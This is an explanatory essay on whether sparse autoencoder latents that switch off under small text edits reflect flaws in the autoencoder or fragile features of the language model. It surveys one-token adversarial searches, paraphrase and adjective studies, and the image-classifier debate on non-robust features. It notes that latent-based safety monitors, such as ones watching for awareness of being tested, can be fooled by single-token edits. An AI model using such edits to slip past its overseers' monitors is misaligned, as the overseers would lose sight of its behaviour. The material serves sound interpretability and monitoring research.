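# Do fragile sparse autoencoder latents reflect fragile features of the model?

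## Sparse autoencoders, latents and small perturbations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The larger network turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning on its own. An SAE rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents, and many of them correspond to a recognizable property, such as a language, a topic or a tone. A latent is zero on most inputs, so researchers tend to read a non-zero value as a sign that the model represents the corresponding property.

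Small edits to the input make that reading less certain. Changing one word of a sentence can switch latents on or off even when a reader would say the meaning is much the same. The SAE may be unstable, or the model itself may rely on properties that a small edit can reverse, and the latents may be tracking them correctly.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe how the company's researchers use SAEs. They take transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and find the important latents active in them, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They then use those latents as probes on other transcripts or as parts of a map of the computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less weight on decomposing whole models and more on near-term safety work, including monitors that inspect internal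 activity directly. A monitor built on latents can miss a behaviour that is still going on inside the model if the flips come from the SAE. If the flips come from the model, they are evidence about it, and a smoother SAE would hide them.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, it computes one vector for each token position, called the activation and written h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how h builds up in a transformer, the standard design. The activation starts as a vector that represents the token alone. Each layer then adds one update from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and another from a block that transforms what is already at the position. A disturbance at the first layer therefore stays in the sum unless a later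 update cancels it, and an edit to one token also changes the activations at later positions.

A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so that h is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

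Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on synthetic data to test whether they would store features this way. With two dimensions and five features, a network stored only the two most important features when the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

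*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example of superposition, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, −1 that only the second is, and 0 that neither is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear on one in ten thousand, so the code rarely fails when features are rare. However, a readout for one feature still picks up some false signal, or interference, from other features whose directions overlap with its own.

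We don't yet know whether large language models work this way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in current models are understandable without an SAE. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. If Cammarata is right, SAE latents still flip, but we could attribute less of the flipping to crowded directions.

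### How an SAE computes its latents

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the latent values z from the activation, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has a row w in the encoder matrix W_enc and a matching entry b in the bias. The encoder computes the latent's *pre-activation*, a = w·h + b, which is larger the further h extends along w. The rule φ then sets most latents to zero. Each latent also has a column in the decoder, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation ĥ. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

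Three choices of φ are common, and they differ in where they draw the line between zero and non-zero.

- **ReLU** keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own positive threshold θ, learned in training. A pre-activation above θ passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k.

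Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why researchers moved away from plain ReLU. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias b removes them, but it also shrinks every correct value by the same amount. A separate threshold θ removes the weak values without changing the strong ones, but it also makes the latent jump from θ to zero when the pre-activation falls below θ.

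Training pulls in two directions. The SAE should rebuild h accurately, and it should do so with few non-zero latents. For a JumpReLU SAE the quantity to minimise is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents),

where λ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. Older ReLU SAEs penalise the sum of the latent values instead of their number, and TopK needs no penalty because k fixes the count. In none of these versions does the objective contain a term for how z changes when the input changes slightly, or for what the model goes on to compute from h. An SAE can score well and be steady, or score well and be jumpy.

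### Where a latent's label comes from

To label a latent after training, researchers run the SAE over a large body of text and collect the passages where the latent has its highest values. A person or a language model then reads the passages and writes a label for what they have in common, such as "contract law". Researchers often check a label by testing how well it predicts where the latent is active in other text. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for many open models.

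The label therefore summarizes the ordinary text that activates the latent most strongly. It gives little information about low values near the cut-off, and even less about deliberately altered inputs. It also describes only inputs, so two latents could both be labeled "contract law" even if the model's later layers respond strongly to one latent's direction and hardly at all to the other's.

### What counts as a small perturbation

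A perturbation is a change to the input. Some perturbations are arbitrary, such as random noise or a reworded phrase. An adversarial perturbation is the result of searching changes of a permitted size for the one with the largest effect.

The permitted size of a perturbation is easy to define for images. An image is a grid of numbers, and the experimenter caps how far each number may move, often at 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The altered picture then looks almost identical to a person, so the right answer stays the same. The experimenter can also shrink the cap towards zero and watch a response fade as the change gets smaller.

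Text has no such dial. The least one can do is change a single token, and that swaps the whole starting vector at its position for a different one. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of single-token insertions, deletions or replacements between two texts. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, work at the minimum: their attacks replace one token or append one. To get from a small edit to a small change of meaning, they assume that the distance in meaning between two texts always lies between two fixed multiples of the edit distance:

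L₁ × (edit distance) ≤ (distance in meaning) ≤ L₂ × (edit distance)

The argument depends on the right-hand half, which is informative only when L₂ is small enough that no single edit moves the meaning far. If distances in meaning have any upper limit, a large enough L₂ makes that half true, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. Ordinary language easily violates the assumption when L₂ is small. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" can differ by one token, and any latent that tracks safety claims ought to change between them. One edit also changes a larger share of a short text. The news headlines that Li and colleagues use are 5 to 10 tokens long, so one token is a tenth to a fifth of the text.

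A synonym swap is a better candidate for a small edit because it aims to preserve meaning, though few synonyms match in tone and typical context. A latent is called *fragile* if it flips under edits that seem too small to justify the change. That judgment depends on whether size is measured in tokens, in meaning to a reader, or in how far the edit moves h, since an edit can be small by one measure and large by another.

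### From an edit to a flip

Write x for the input. The model computes h from x, and its later layers compute the output from h. The SAE sits on a side branch:

x → h → later layers → output

x → h → z → ĥ

When the model runs normally, the latents z do not feed back into it, so a latent dropping from 0.6 to zero does not itself change the output. Any effect the edit has on the output comes through h. The latents affect the output only if a researcher inserts them into the computation, for instance by passing ĥ to the later layers in place of h.

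Now suppose that an edit moves the activation from h to h + Δh. The latent's pre-activation goes from w·h + b to w·(h + Δh) + b. Subtract the first from the second, and the bias and the term w·h both cancel:

Δa = w·Δh

The identity is exact for edits of any size because everything in the encoder before φ is linear. The dot product w·Δh is the length of w times the length of Δh times the cosine of the angle between them. If the edit doesn't change h, no latent can flip, however sensitive the SAE is. If h moves at right angles to w, even a long way, this latent's pre-activation doesn't change. A latent can flip only if h moves and the encoder responds to that movement, and φ then determines whether the response is enough to flip it.

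An invented example shows how much the effect of an edit depends on φ. Four latents have pre-activations of 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −1.0, and an edit lowers the second by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.15.

| Rule | Latents before | Latents after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 0.4, 0.45, 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, every θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0.45, 0 | 2 |

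The activation moved in the same way each time. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k latents with the largest pre-activations, so a latent can drop to zero because another's pre-activation rose, even if its own did not change. This still requires some row of the encoder to react to Δh.

### Two readings of a fragile latent

On one reading, the flip is a *decomposition artifact*, meaning that the SAE produces it without any corresponding change in what the model computes with. The latent could turn off because the row w picks up a part of Δh that the later layers do not respond to, or because another latent takes its place in the top k. A better dictionary would then fix the problem.

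On the other reading, it is a *faithful flip*, meaning that the edit changed a feature, the later layers respond to that change, and the latent tracked it. The fragility then belongs to the model, and a better dictionary would not remove such flips. There is precedent for this in work on image classifiers, which has argued that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

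The identity Δa = w·Δh is consistent with both interpretations, since both need a Δh and an encoder that reacts to it. Both also remain possible when Δh is short compared with h. The later layers also take weighted sums of h, so a short movement in the right direction can have a large effect on them, just as it can on a latent. The interpretations differ on whether the model's later computation responds to the part of Δh that made the latent flip.

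Both can be partly true. In one SAE, some latents may flip because a feature of the model changed, and others because of the SAE itself. The proportions could vary with the model, the layer and the kind of edit. A single flip can also have both causes. For example, if the pre-activation of the second latent in the table accurately measures a real feature, that feature weakened by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4, and the later layers may well respond to the change. Under JumpReLU, the latent fell by 0.6, to zero, so it overstates the change threefold.

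## How much latents change when an input is edited slightly

Some researchers measure how fragile latents are by searching for the edit that disturbs them most. Others make ordinary edits, such as synonyms and paraphrases, and count the latents that change. Searching produces much larger changes, but the edits it finds are also more likely to alter the text's meaning.

### One-token edits found by search

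Li and colleagues ran the main search experiment on three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used pretrained SAEs with roughly 16,000 to 131,000 latents, each attached to a middle or later layer of its model. The texts were harmful requests, news headlines, sentences from film reviews, and short statements about art and science.

To compare two texts, they list the k latents with the highest values on each and count how many appear on both lists:

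overlap = (latents on both lists) / k

A text overlaps 100% with itself. Unrelated texts also overlap somewhat, because some latents are active on almost any text. In four printed examples, pairs of unrelated texts shared 27 to 29% of their top latents.

The search can replace or append only one token. It tries many candidates, keeps the one that changes the latents most, and repeats this for a few rounds. The chosen edit cut the overlap in top latents with the original text to about 20 to 30%, averaged over the positions attacked. So after one edit, a text can have as few top latents in common with its original version as with a text on another subject. For example, "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" kept 24% of its top latents when the search replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a name from Apple's programming tools.

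The search can also steer the latents towards those of a chosen text, which roughly doubled their overlap with the latents of an unrelated target. For example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the overlap with a headline about the runner El Guerrouj from 27% to 61%.

In a further test, Li and colleagues picked single latents and searched for an edit that would switch each one on or off. They succeeded for over 60% of the chosen latents, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. Changing "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" moved one latent from 4th place in the ranking to 1,247th. They consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the latents with the lowest values. Many of those are probably dead, meaning no input activates them. All the searches ran on a single graphics processor, so a longer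 search might well find more damaging edits.

### Synonym swaps

To test more typical edits than the worst cases found by search, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, for 50 versions of each text, each with one token replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original was 66 to 73%, depending on the model and the SAE, but none of the individually chosen latents flipped in either direction in any of the five combinations of model and SAE.

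These results are compatible because they concern different latents. For the single-latent test, Li and colleagues picked the latents that were most or least active on the text. The most active latents would need a large drop to reach zero, and the least active may be dead. The test left out latents with middling values, which are closer to the cut-off and need only a small change to flip. The zero result therefore shows that synonyms leave the strongest latents on, but not how many of the weaker ones flip.

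The overlap measure has the opposite weakness, because it registers changes smaller than a flip. A latent that falls from rank k to rank k + 1 drops off the list, even if its value has barely changed and is still well above zero. A 30-point fall in overlap could therefore involve far fewer flips than a reader might infer from it.

It is also hard to say why synonyms do so much less damage than searched edits, because the two tests differ in two ways. The search picks the worst of many candidates, while the synonym test averages over its candidates. The synonym test also requires edits to preserve meaning, which the search does not. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

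### Whether the model still represents the topic

Li and colleagues then checked whether the edits found by search had disturbed the model as well as the latents. They used linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and give a yes or no answer. One probe detected harmful requests, and the others detected business news, positive sentiment, and art or the humanities. Each was right on at least 90% of the unedited texts.

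Li and colleagues next ran each probe on 600 edited texts. The share of texts in which a probe missed its topic rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The rise was largest for positive sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, and three of the four probes in Llama 3 8B showed no rise. The models' summaries of the edited texts also rarely mentioned the inserted token. Li and colleagues conclude that their edits leave the model's internal representations largely intact.

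This is evidence for a decomposition artifact. If most of the top latents change but the activation still carries the topic almost as clearly as before, the latents seem to exaggerate how much the activation changed. Someone who read only the latents of the edited Office Depot headline might think the model now represented a different subject, even though the business probe would usually still detect business news.

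However, a probe measures only one direction in the activation. If an edit moves the activation by Δh, the probe's sum changes by p·Δh and a latent's pre-activation changes by w·Δh, where p is the probe's weights and w is the latent's encoder weights. The probe's sum can stay almost the same while the latent's pre-activation changes a lot, and the later layers may respond to the movement along w.

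A topic like business news is also unusually easy to detect after a small edit, because several words of a headline indicate it and the probe can use all of them. "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" still contains a company, a cut and a workforce, so losing one clue seldom changes the probe's output. The latents that flipped may stand for finer properties, such as whether the cut is planned or already made. If one token can disrupt the model's representation of those properties, the latents have tracked it correctly, and the business probe would not detect the change.

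The comparison is also uneven because the search targeted the latents, while the probes were tested only on the edits it produced. A search that targeted the probes might make them fail more often. Li and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to the model. They found that searches meant only to disrupt the original latents worked better in deeper layers, and suggest that small changes to the input may cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations there. If so, some of the instability arises before the SAE is applied.

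### Edits that change the meaning

A third possibility is that neither the SAE nor the model is fragile, and the latents changed because the edit changed what the text says. Removing "Depot" from the headline removes the company's name. The search also replaced "commit" with "Ethereum" in "how to commit insider trading", which brings in a cryptocurrency, and changed "aesthetics meets ethics" to "aesthetics meets Hypothesis". A latent for ethics should switch off after that last edit, and one for programming should switch on when "UITableView" appears. Many of the tokens the search chose are fragments of code or foreign words, and a human reader would find the edited sentences odd too.

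Another result fits this explanation. When Li and colleagues applied edits found on one model to another, the edits were noticeably weaker but still changed many of the top latents. A flaw peculiar to one SAE would be unlikely to carry over to a different SAE on a different model. A change of meaning would carry over, but so would a fragile feature that both models had learned, so transfer alone can't distinguish a change of meaning from a fragile feature.

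This objection applies less to the synonym test, since most synonyms preserve the main point of a sentence. But no human checked the 50 versions of each text.

### Paraphrases and other ordinary edits

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to paraphrase 300 English sentences, and native speakers approved or corrected each paraphrase. Karne also used Serbian text, which can be written in Latin or Cyrillic with a fixed conversion between the two. Switching alphabets changes the characters but not the language, wording or meaning. The model studied was Gemma 3 27B, and the SAEs had only about 10 to 20 active latents at a time.

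Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a broader study with less checking. They applied several kinds of edit, none found by search, to 1,000 English prompts and recorded the latents of 27 SAEs on eight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Every edit preserved a target phrase, and they took the activation at the last token of that phrase.

Both works use the Jaccard overlap, which counts every active latent instead of a top-k list:

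J = (latents active on both texts) / (latents active on at least one)

J is a stricter measure of overlap than the share of latents that stay on. If the two texts have the same number of active latents, that share is 2J/(1 + J), so a J of 0.63 means about 77% stay on.

| Change to the text | Mean J | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One or more minor words swapped | 0.78 | Mei and Ma |
| Serbian moved to the other alphabet | 0.73 | Karne |
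| Punctuation added | 0.69 | Mei and Ma |
| English sentence paraphrased | 0.63 | Karne |
| Serbian compared with Russian translation | 0.50 | Karne |
| English compared with Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | Karne |
| Irrelevant sentence placed in front | 0.38 | Mei and Ma |
| English compared with unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | Karne |

The two sets of figures come from different models and SAEs, so small differences between them mean little, but ordinary edits clearly change the latents much less than edits found by search. A checked paraphrase replaces roughly a quarter of the active latents. The active latents of an English sentence overlap three times as much with those of its Russian paraphrase as with those of an unrelated Russian sentence, so many latents follow meaning.

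The number of changed characters poorly predicts how many latents flip. Switching a Serbian sentence between the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets changes nearly every letter, but it disturbs the latents less than rewording an English sentence does. In Mei and Ma's data, adding punctuation, such as a comma after "tickets" in "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert", switched off 19% of the active latents on average. Swapping minor words, such as changing "Maya" to "Olivia", switched off only 13%, although most readers would say that the new name changes the sentence more than the comma does.

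Adding an irrelevant sentence before the prompt switched off 47% of the latents, even though the target phrase was unchanged. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added sentence in Pythia, the smallest model they tested, the change in the most responsive latents shrank to about 5% of its former size. The added text was therefore altering the activation the SAE received, through the model's own attention. This result doesn't show whether the later layers respond to that difference.

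The direction of these changes also tends to repeat across similar edits. For each prompt, Mei and Ma picked up to 20 latents that had moved strongly and in a consistent direction, then tried new edits of the same kind. The chosen latents moved the same way 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random latents from the same pool. This rules out pure noise for these latents, but not a fault in the SAE, since a systematic fault would also repeat.

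### Which latents fail on similar texts

Averages over all active latents can hide large differences between them. Karne looked separately at latents whose labels describe content, such as "Olympic athletes", and tested only those that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These latents were still inactive on 7 to 15% of the English paraphrases, depending on the layer. This selection favors latents that stay active when the wording changes, so a typical latent with a content label may well be inactive on more of them.

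Rare latents seem especially unsteady in TopK SAEs. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, common latents stayed active 96 to 99.8% of the time. Rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5 to 5% of activations, stayed active 59 to 65% of the time, and only 47% on a second, larger set of texts. But the comparison favors common latents, because they are active on at least half of all activations and so would often be active on the paraphrase whatever it said.

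Survival also varied by model. Rare latents survived 65 to 67% of paraphrases in Gemma 2 9B and 93 to 99% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. In GPT-2, how far a latent's pre-activation was above the top-k cut-off helped predict whether the latent would switch off. Latents in the group nearest the cut-off switched off 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those in the farthest group.

Two aspects of the experiment limit what we can conclude from these numbers. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from single positions but applied it to activations averaged over all the tokens of a text. They also note that some rare latents may encode wording or grammar, and such latents should switch off when the wording changes.

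In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used each latent's own examples to define which inputs count as similar. They took 15 passages that activate a latent, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. The SAE had about a million latents and was trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with highly predictive labels, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

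Some latents with convincing labels do not activate on passages that people cannot tell apart from ones that activate them. To check whether the new passages that did not activate the latent lacked whatever it responds to, human judges compared 62 of them with the originals, without knowing whether each one had activated the latent. They rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

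Such latents make up 82 of the 1,347 in the group, or about 6%, and that figure is probably too low for the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents, then removed rare ones and those that often switched off when their own example passages were trimmed to about 20 tokens, which left 2,061. Trimming is itself a small edit, so the filter discarded some of the most fragile latents before the test began.

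It may also explain why Tian and colleagues found almost no link between how common a latent is and how reliably it responds, while Huang and colleagues found a strong one. Tian and colleagues also used a JumpReLU SAE, in which the number of latents active at once is not fixed.

### Adding an adjective to a noun

A paraphrase replaces words, so we should expect some latents to turn off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tried an edit that only adds a property. They put one to five adjectives before a noun in the sentence "This is a ___." and compared the latents at the noun's tokens. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay on and some for "yellow" to turn on as well.

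Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20 and 60% of the noun's latents. More adjectives switched off more latents, though the first usually had the largest effect. The loss also tended to grow with depth, reaching about 50% in the later layers after a single adjective. Bolik and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

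They first checked that SAEs can behave additively, as they had expected. They built artificial activations by summing known feature directions and trained small SAEs on them. With enough latents, an SAE's response to two features together closely matched its responses to each one alone, with overlaps mostly between 0.8 and 1. So not every SAE must produce the loss seen in real models. TopK SAEs are an exception, because each latent that joins the top k pushes another out. The artificial features also occurred independently and at a fixed strength, while features in a language model may be correlated and vary in strength.

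Bolik and colleagues checked whether the lost latents had been active in earlier layers by applying the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing to the activations of those earlier layers. About 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The researchers infer that the model may still be using many of these properties and that a single-layer SAE misses them.

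That inference is open to doubt. Before the first layer, the vector at the noun's position represents only the noun, whatever words precede it, so a latent that responds to the word "shovel" could be active in the early layers of both phrases. This early activity doesn't show that the model keeps using the property after the latent switches off.

**Pre-activations.** A latent can be zero because the activation points away from its direction, which makes the pre-activation strongly negative, or because the activation no longer points much along it, which leaves the pre-activation near zero. Among the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80% had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the signal for these latents had disappeared from the activation and that the model had not actively suppressed it. In Mistral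 7B, however, almost all such latents had strongly negative pre-activations, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" means between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's own threshold. If θ is 0.5, pre-activations of 0.49 and 0 both count. At 0.49 the latent is just below its threshold, so the flip may exaggerate a slight weakening, whereas at 0 its signal has disappeared. The 80% figure includes both cases, so we can't use it to work out how often the SAE overstated the change.

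**Interference.** The adjective might also push the activation in directions that overlap with the noun's latents. To simulate this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of the SAE's decoder directions to the noun's activation, scaled to the activation's length. In some layers of the Gemma models, positive mixtures switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did. But the simulated loss was concentrated in the early and middle layers, while the real loss grows with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, mixtures of every kind caused heavy losses, although real adjectives switched off latents at rates similar to Gemma's. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause. But a real adjective doesn't add a random mixture, so interference between related features could matter more than the simulation suggests.

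In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for algebra might activate on an algebra problem while the latent for mathematics stays off. The Gemma SAEs were trained with Matryoshka, a method that reduces absorption, but they still lost latents in much the same way as the other SAEs. This counts against absorption as the main explanation for the losses. A comparison within a single model would have been cleaner, though, because the SAEs trained without Matryoshka all belonged to other models.

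Some of the losses may be correct. A latent that represents "a noun directly after *a*" should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words. This would help explain why the first adjective matters most. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the model represents a bare noun differently from a noun with a description.

In another experiment that supports this, they compared words within categories such as birds and measured similarity by the latents that two words shared. This similarity had almost no relation to people's judgments of which birds are typical, but it tended to agree with how close the words' activations were. An edit that looks trivial to a person may therefore be a larger change inside the model, and the latents may reflect that change. But agreement between whole sets of latents is weak evidence about any single flip, and none of these checks measured whether the model's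 later layers respond when a latent of the noun switches off.

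## Non-robust features and model quirks

When a small change to the input flips a latent, the flip can be faithful only if the model's own computation changes too. Image classifiers are the best-studied models with this sensitivity. A perturbation too faint for a person to see can change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "deer". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that many such perturbations work because they reverse patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images. Earlier explanations had mostly treated the effect as an aberration, caused by overfitting on a limited set of training images or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If language models also rely on predictive patterns that small changes can reverse, some fragile latents may be tracking those patterns accurately.

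A model can also be brittle because of a *model quirk*, a weakness peculiar to that trained model that doesn't reflect a predictive pattern in the data. Since 2019, researchers have debated how many adversarial perturbations exploit predictive patterns and how many exploit quirks.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. This definition includes functions that no model has learned, so it is broader than a property that the model represents. For simplicity, they consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset.

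A feature is **ρ-useful** if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

Here E means the average over images x and their labels y. A feature is **γ-robustly useful** if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but an attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero, so that it points towards the wrong class.

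Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for the simplest features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. Suppose the weights have length 1, the sum has standard deviation s across the dataset, and the perturbation can have any length up to ε. Then

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε / s

For example, suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.3 and ε is 0.5. Images vary widely along the first feature's direction (s = 5), so the attacker can subtract only 0.1, and the feature remains useful at 0.2. They vary little along the second's (s = 1), so the attacker can subtract 0.5, which lowers its usefulness to −0.2. A feature of this kind is fragile when ordinary images vary little along its direction.

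Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to be accurate on unperturbed images, so it favors useful features whether or not they are robust. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features by searching for a damaging perturbation of each training image and training the classifier to classify the perturbed image correctly.

The formal definition of a "useful, non-robust feature" is too broad to settle much by itself, so the case for such features depends on experiments. Goh shows that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a useless, easily perturbed one also meets the definition, although neither is both predictive and fragile. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

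### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from it as follows:

1. Train a standard classifier on the ordinary images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Search for a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer with the target class.
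4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that a picture of a cat might now have the label "deer".
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each pixel value by about 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels.

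If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new classifier would learn to associate those quirks with the labels. This wouldn't help it classify ordinary images, so it should do no better than chance on them. If the perturbations instead add patterns that real deer photographs also contain, the new classifier can learn those patterns and recognize real deer.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each target was random, so an image's visible content was almost unrelated to its label. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The second version is a harder test because the visible content predicts the label in training but gives the wrong answer at test time. A classifier that learned to label cat shapes "deer" would get every ordinary cat wrong.

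Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The last column of the table gives the original results on a version of ImageNet (a large photograph collection) with nine broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Nine-class ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
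| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |
| None (guessing) | 10% | 10% | 11% |

All the classifiers trained on "wrong" labels did far better than chance, but the random-target results partly reflect robust features. A perturbation towards "deer" may also make the image slightly more deer-like in a robust way, and a new classifier can learn from that faint trace when the rest of the visible content is unrelated to the label. To estimate this effect, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.5% with random targets but only 6.8%, below chance, with fixed ones.

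The fixed-target result is therefore the better evidence. Ilyas and colleagues supported it with a control that rebuilt the dataset using an adversarially trained classifier, which relies less on non-robust features. A new classifier trained on this dataset got only 5.8% of ordinary images right. It had learned the shifted labels from the visible content, and scored 65.5% when the test labels were shifted the same way.

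With the standard classifier's perturbations, the new classifier scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Ilyas and colleagues take this to mean that it preferred the non-robust patterns to the visible ones, but the preference seems to depend on the setup. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a smaller network and larger perturbations, and the new classifier scored 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. When Nakkiran capped the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation, the new classifier did worse on the correct labels (23.7%) than on the shifted ones (40.4%). Still, 23.7% is well above chance, and the visible patterns can't explain it because they lead to the wrong labels.

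### What these results show about data and models

The experiment shows that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. It also shows that standard attacks on a standard classifier change these patterns, because otherwise a new classifier trained on the perturbed images could not have learned anything about ordinary ones. The experiment doesn't establish how much of a normal classifier's accuracy comes from such patterns, or whether every successful attack uses them.

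Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this second limit explicit in *Discussion and Author Responses*, where they say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They claim that fixing a model's bugs won't remove its vulnerability as long as it also uses fragile patterns that help it predict correctly.

A second pair of datasets tests how far the vulnerability depends on the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took another image at random and altered it until an adversarially trained classifier's last internal layer gave nearly the same values for both. They then gave the altered image the first one's label, aiming to keep only patterns that the robust classifier uses. A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way correctly classified 85.4% of unperturbed test images and 48.2% under adversarial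 perturbations of length 0.25, compared with 4.5% under the same perturbations for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. When they built the dataset with a standard classifier instead, accuracy was 87.7% on unperturbed images and 0.8% under adversarial perturbations.

The same training procedure can therefore give a more or less robust classifier depending on the training images. But training on the "robust" dataset recovered only part of the benefit of adversarial training, which gave 82.5% accuracy against the same perturbations. The gap was wider in the replication by Crawford and colleagues, who allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255. Their classifier trained on the robust dataset was right on 2.0% of attacked images, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier.

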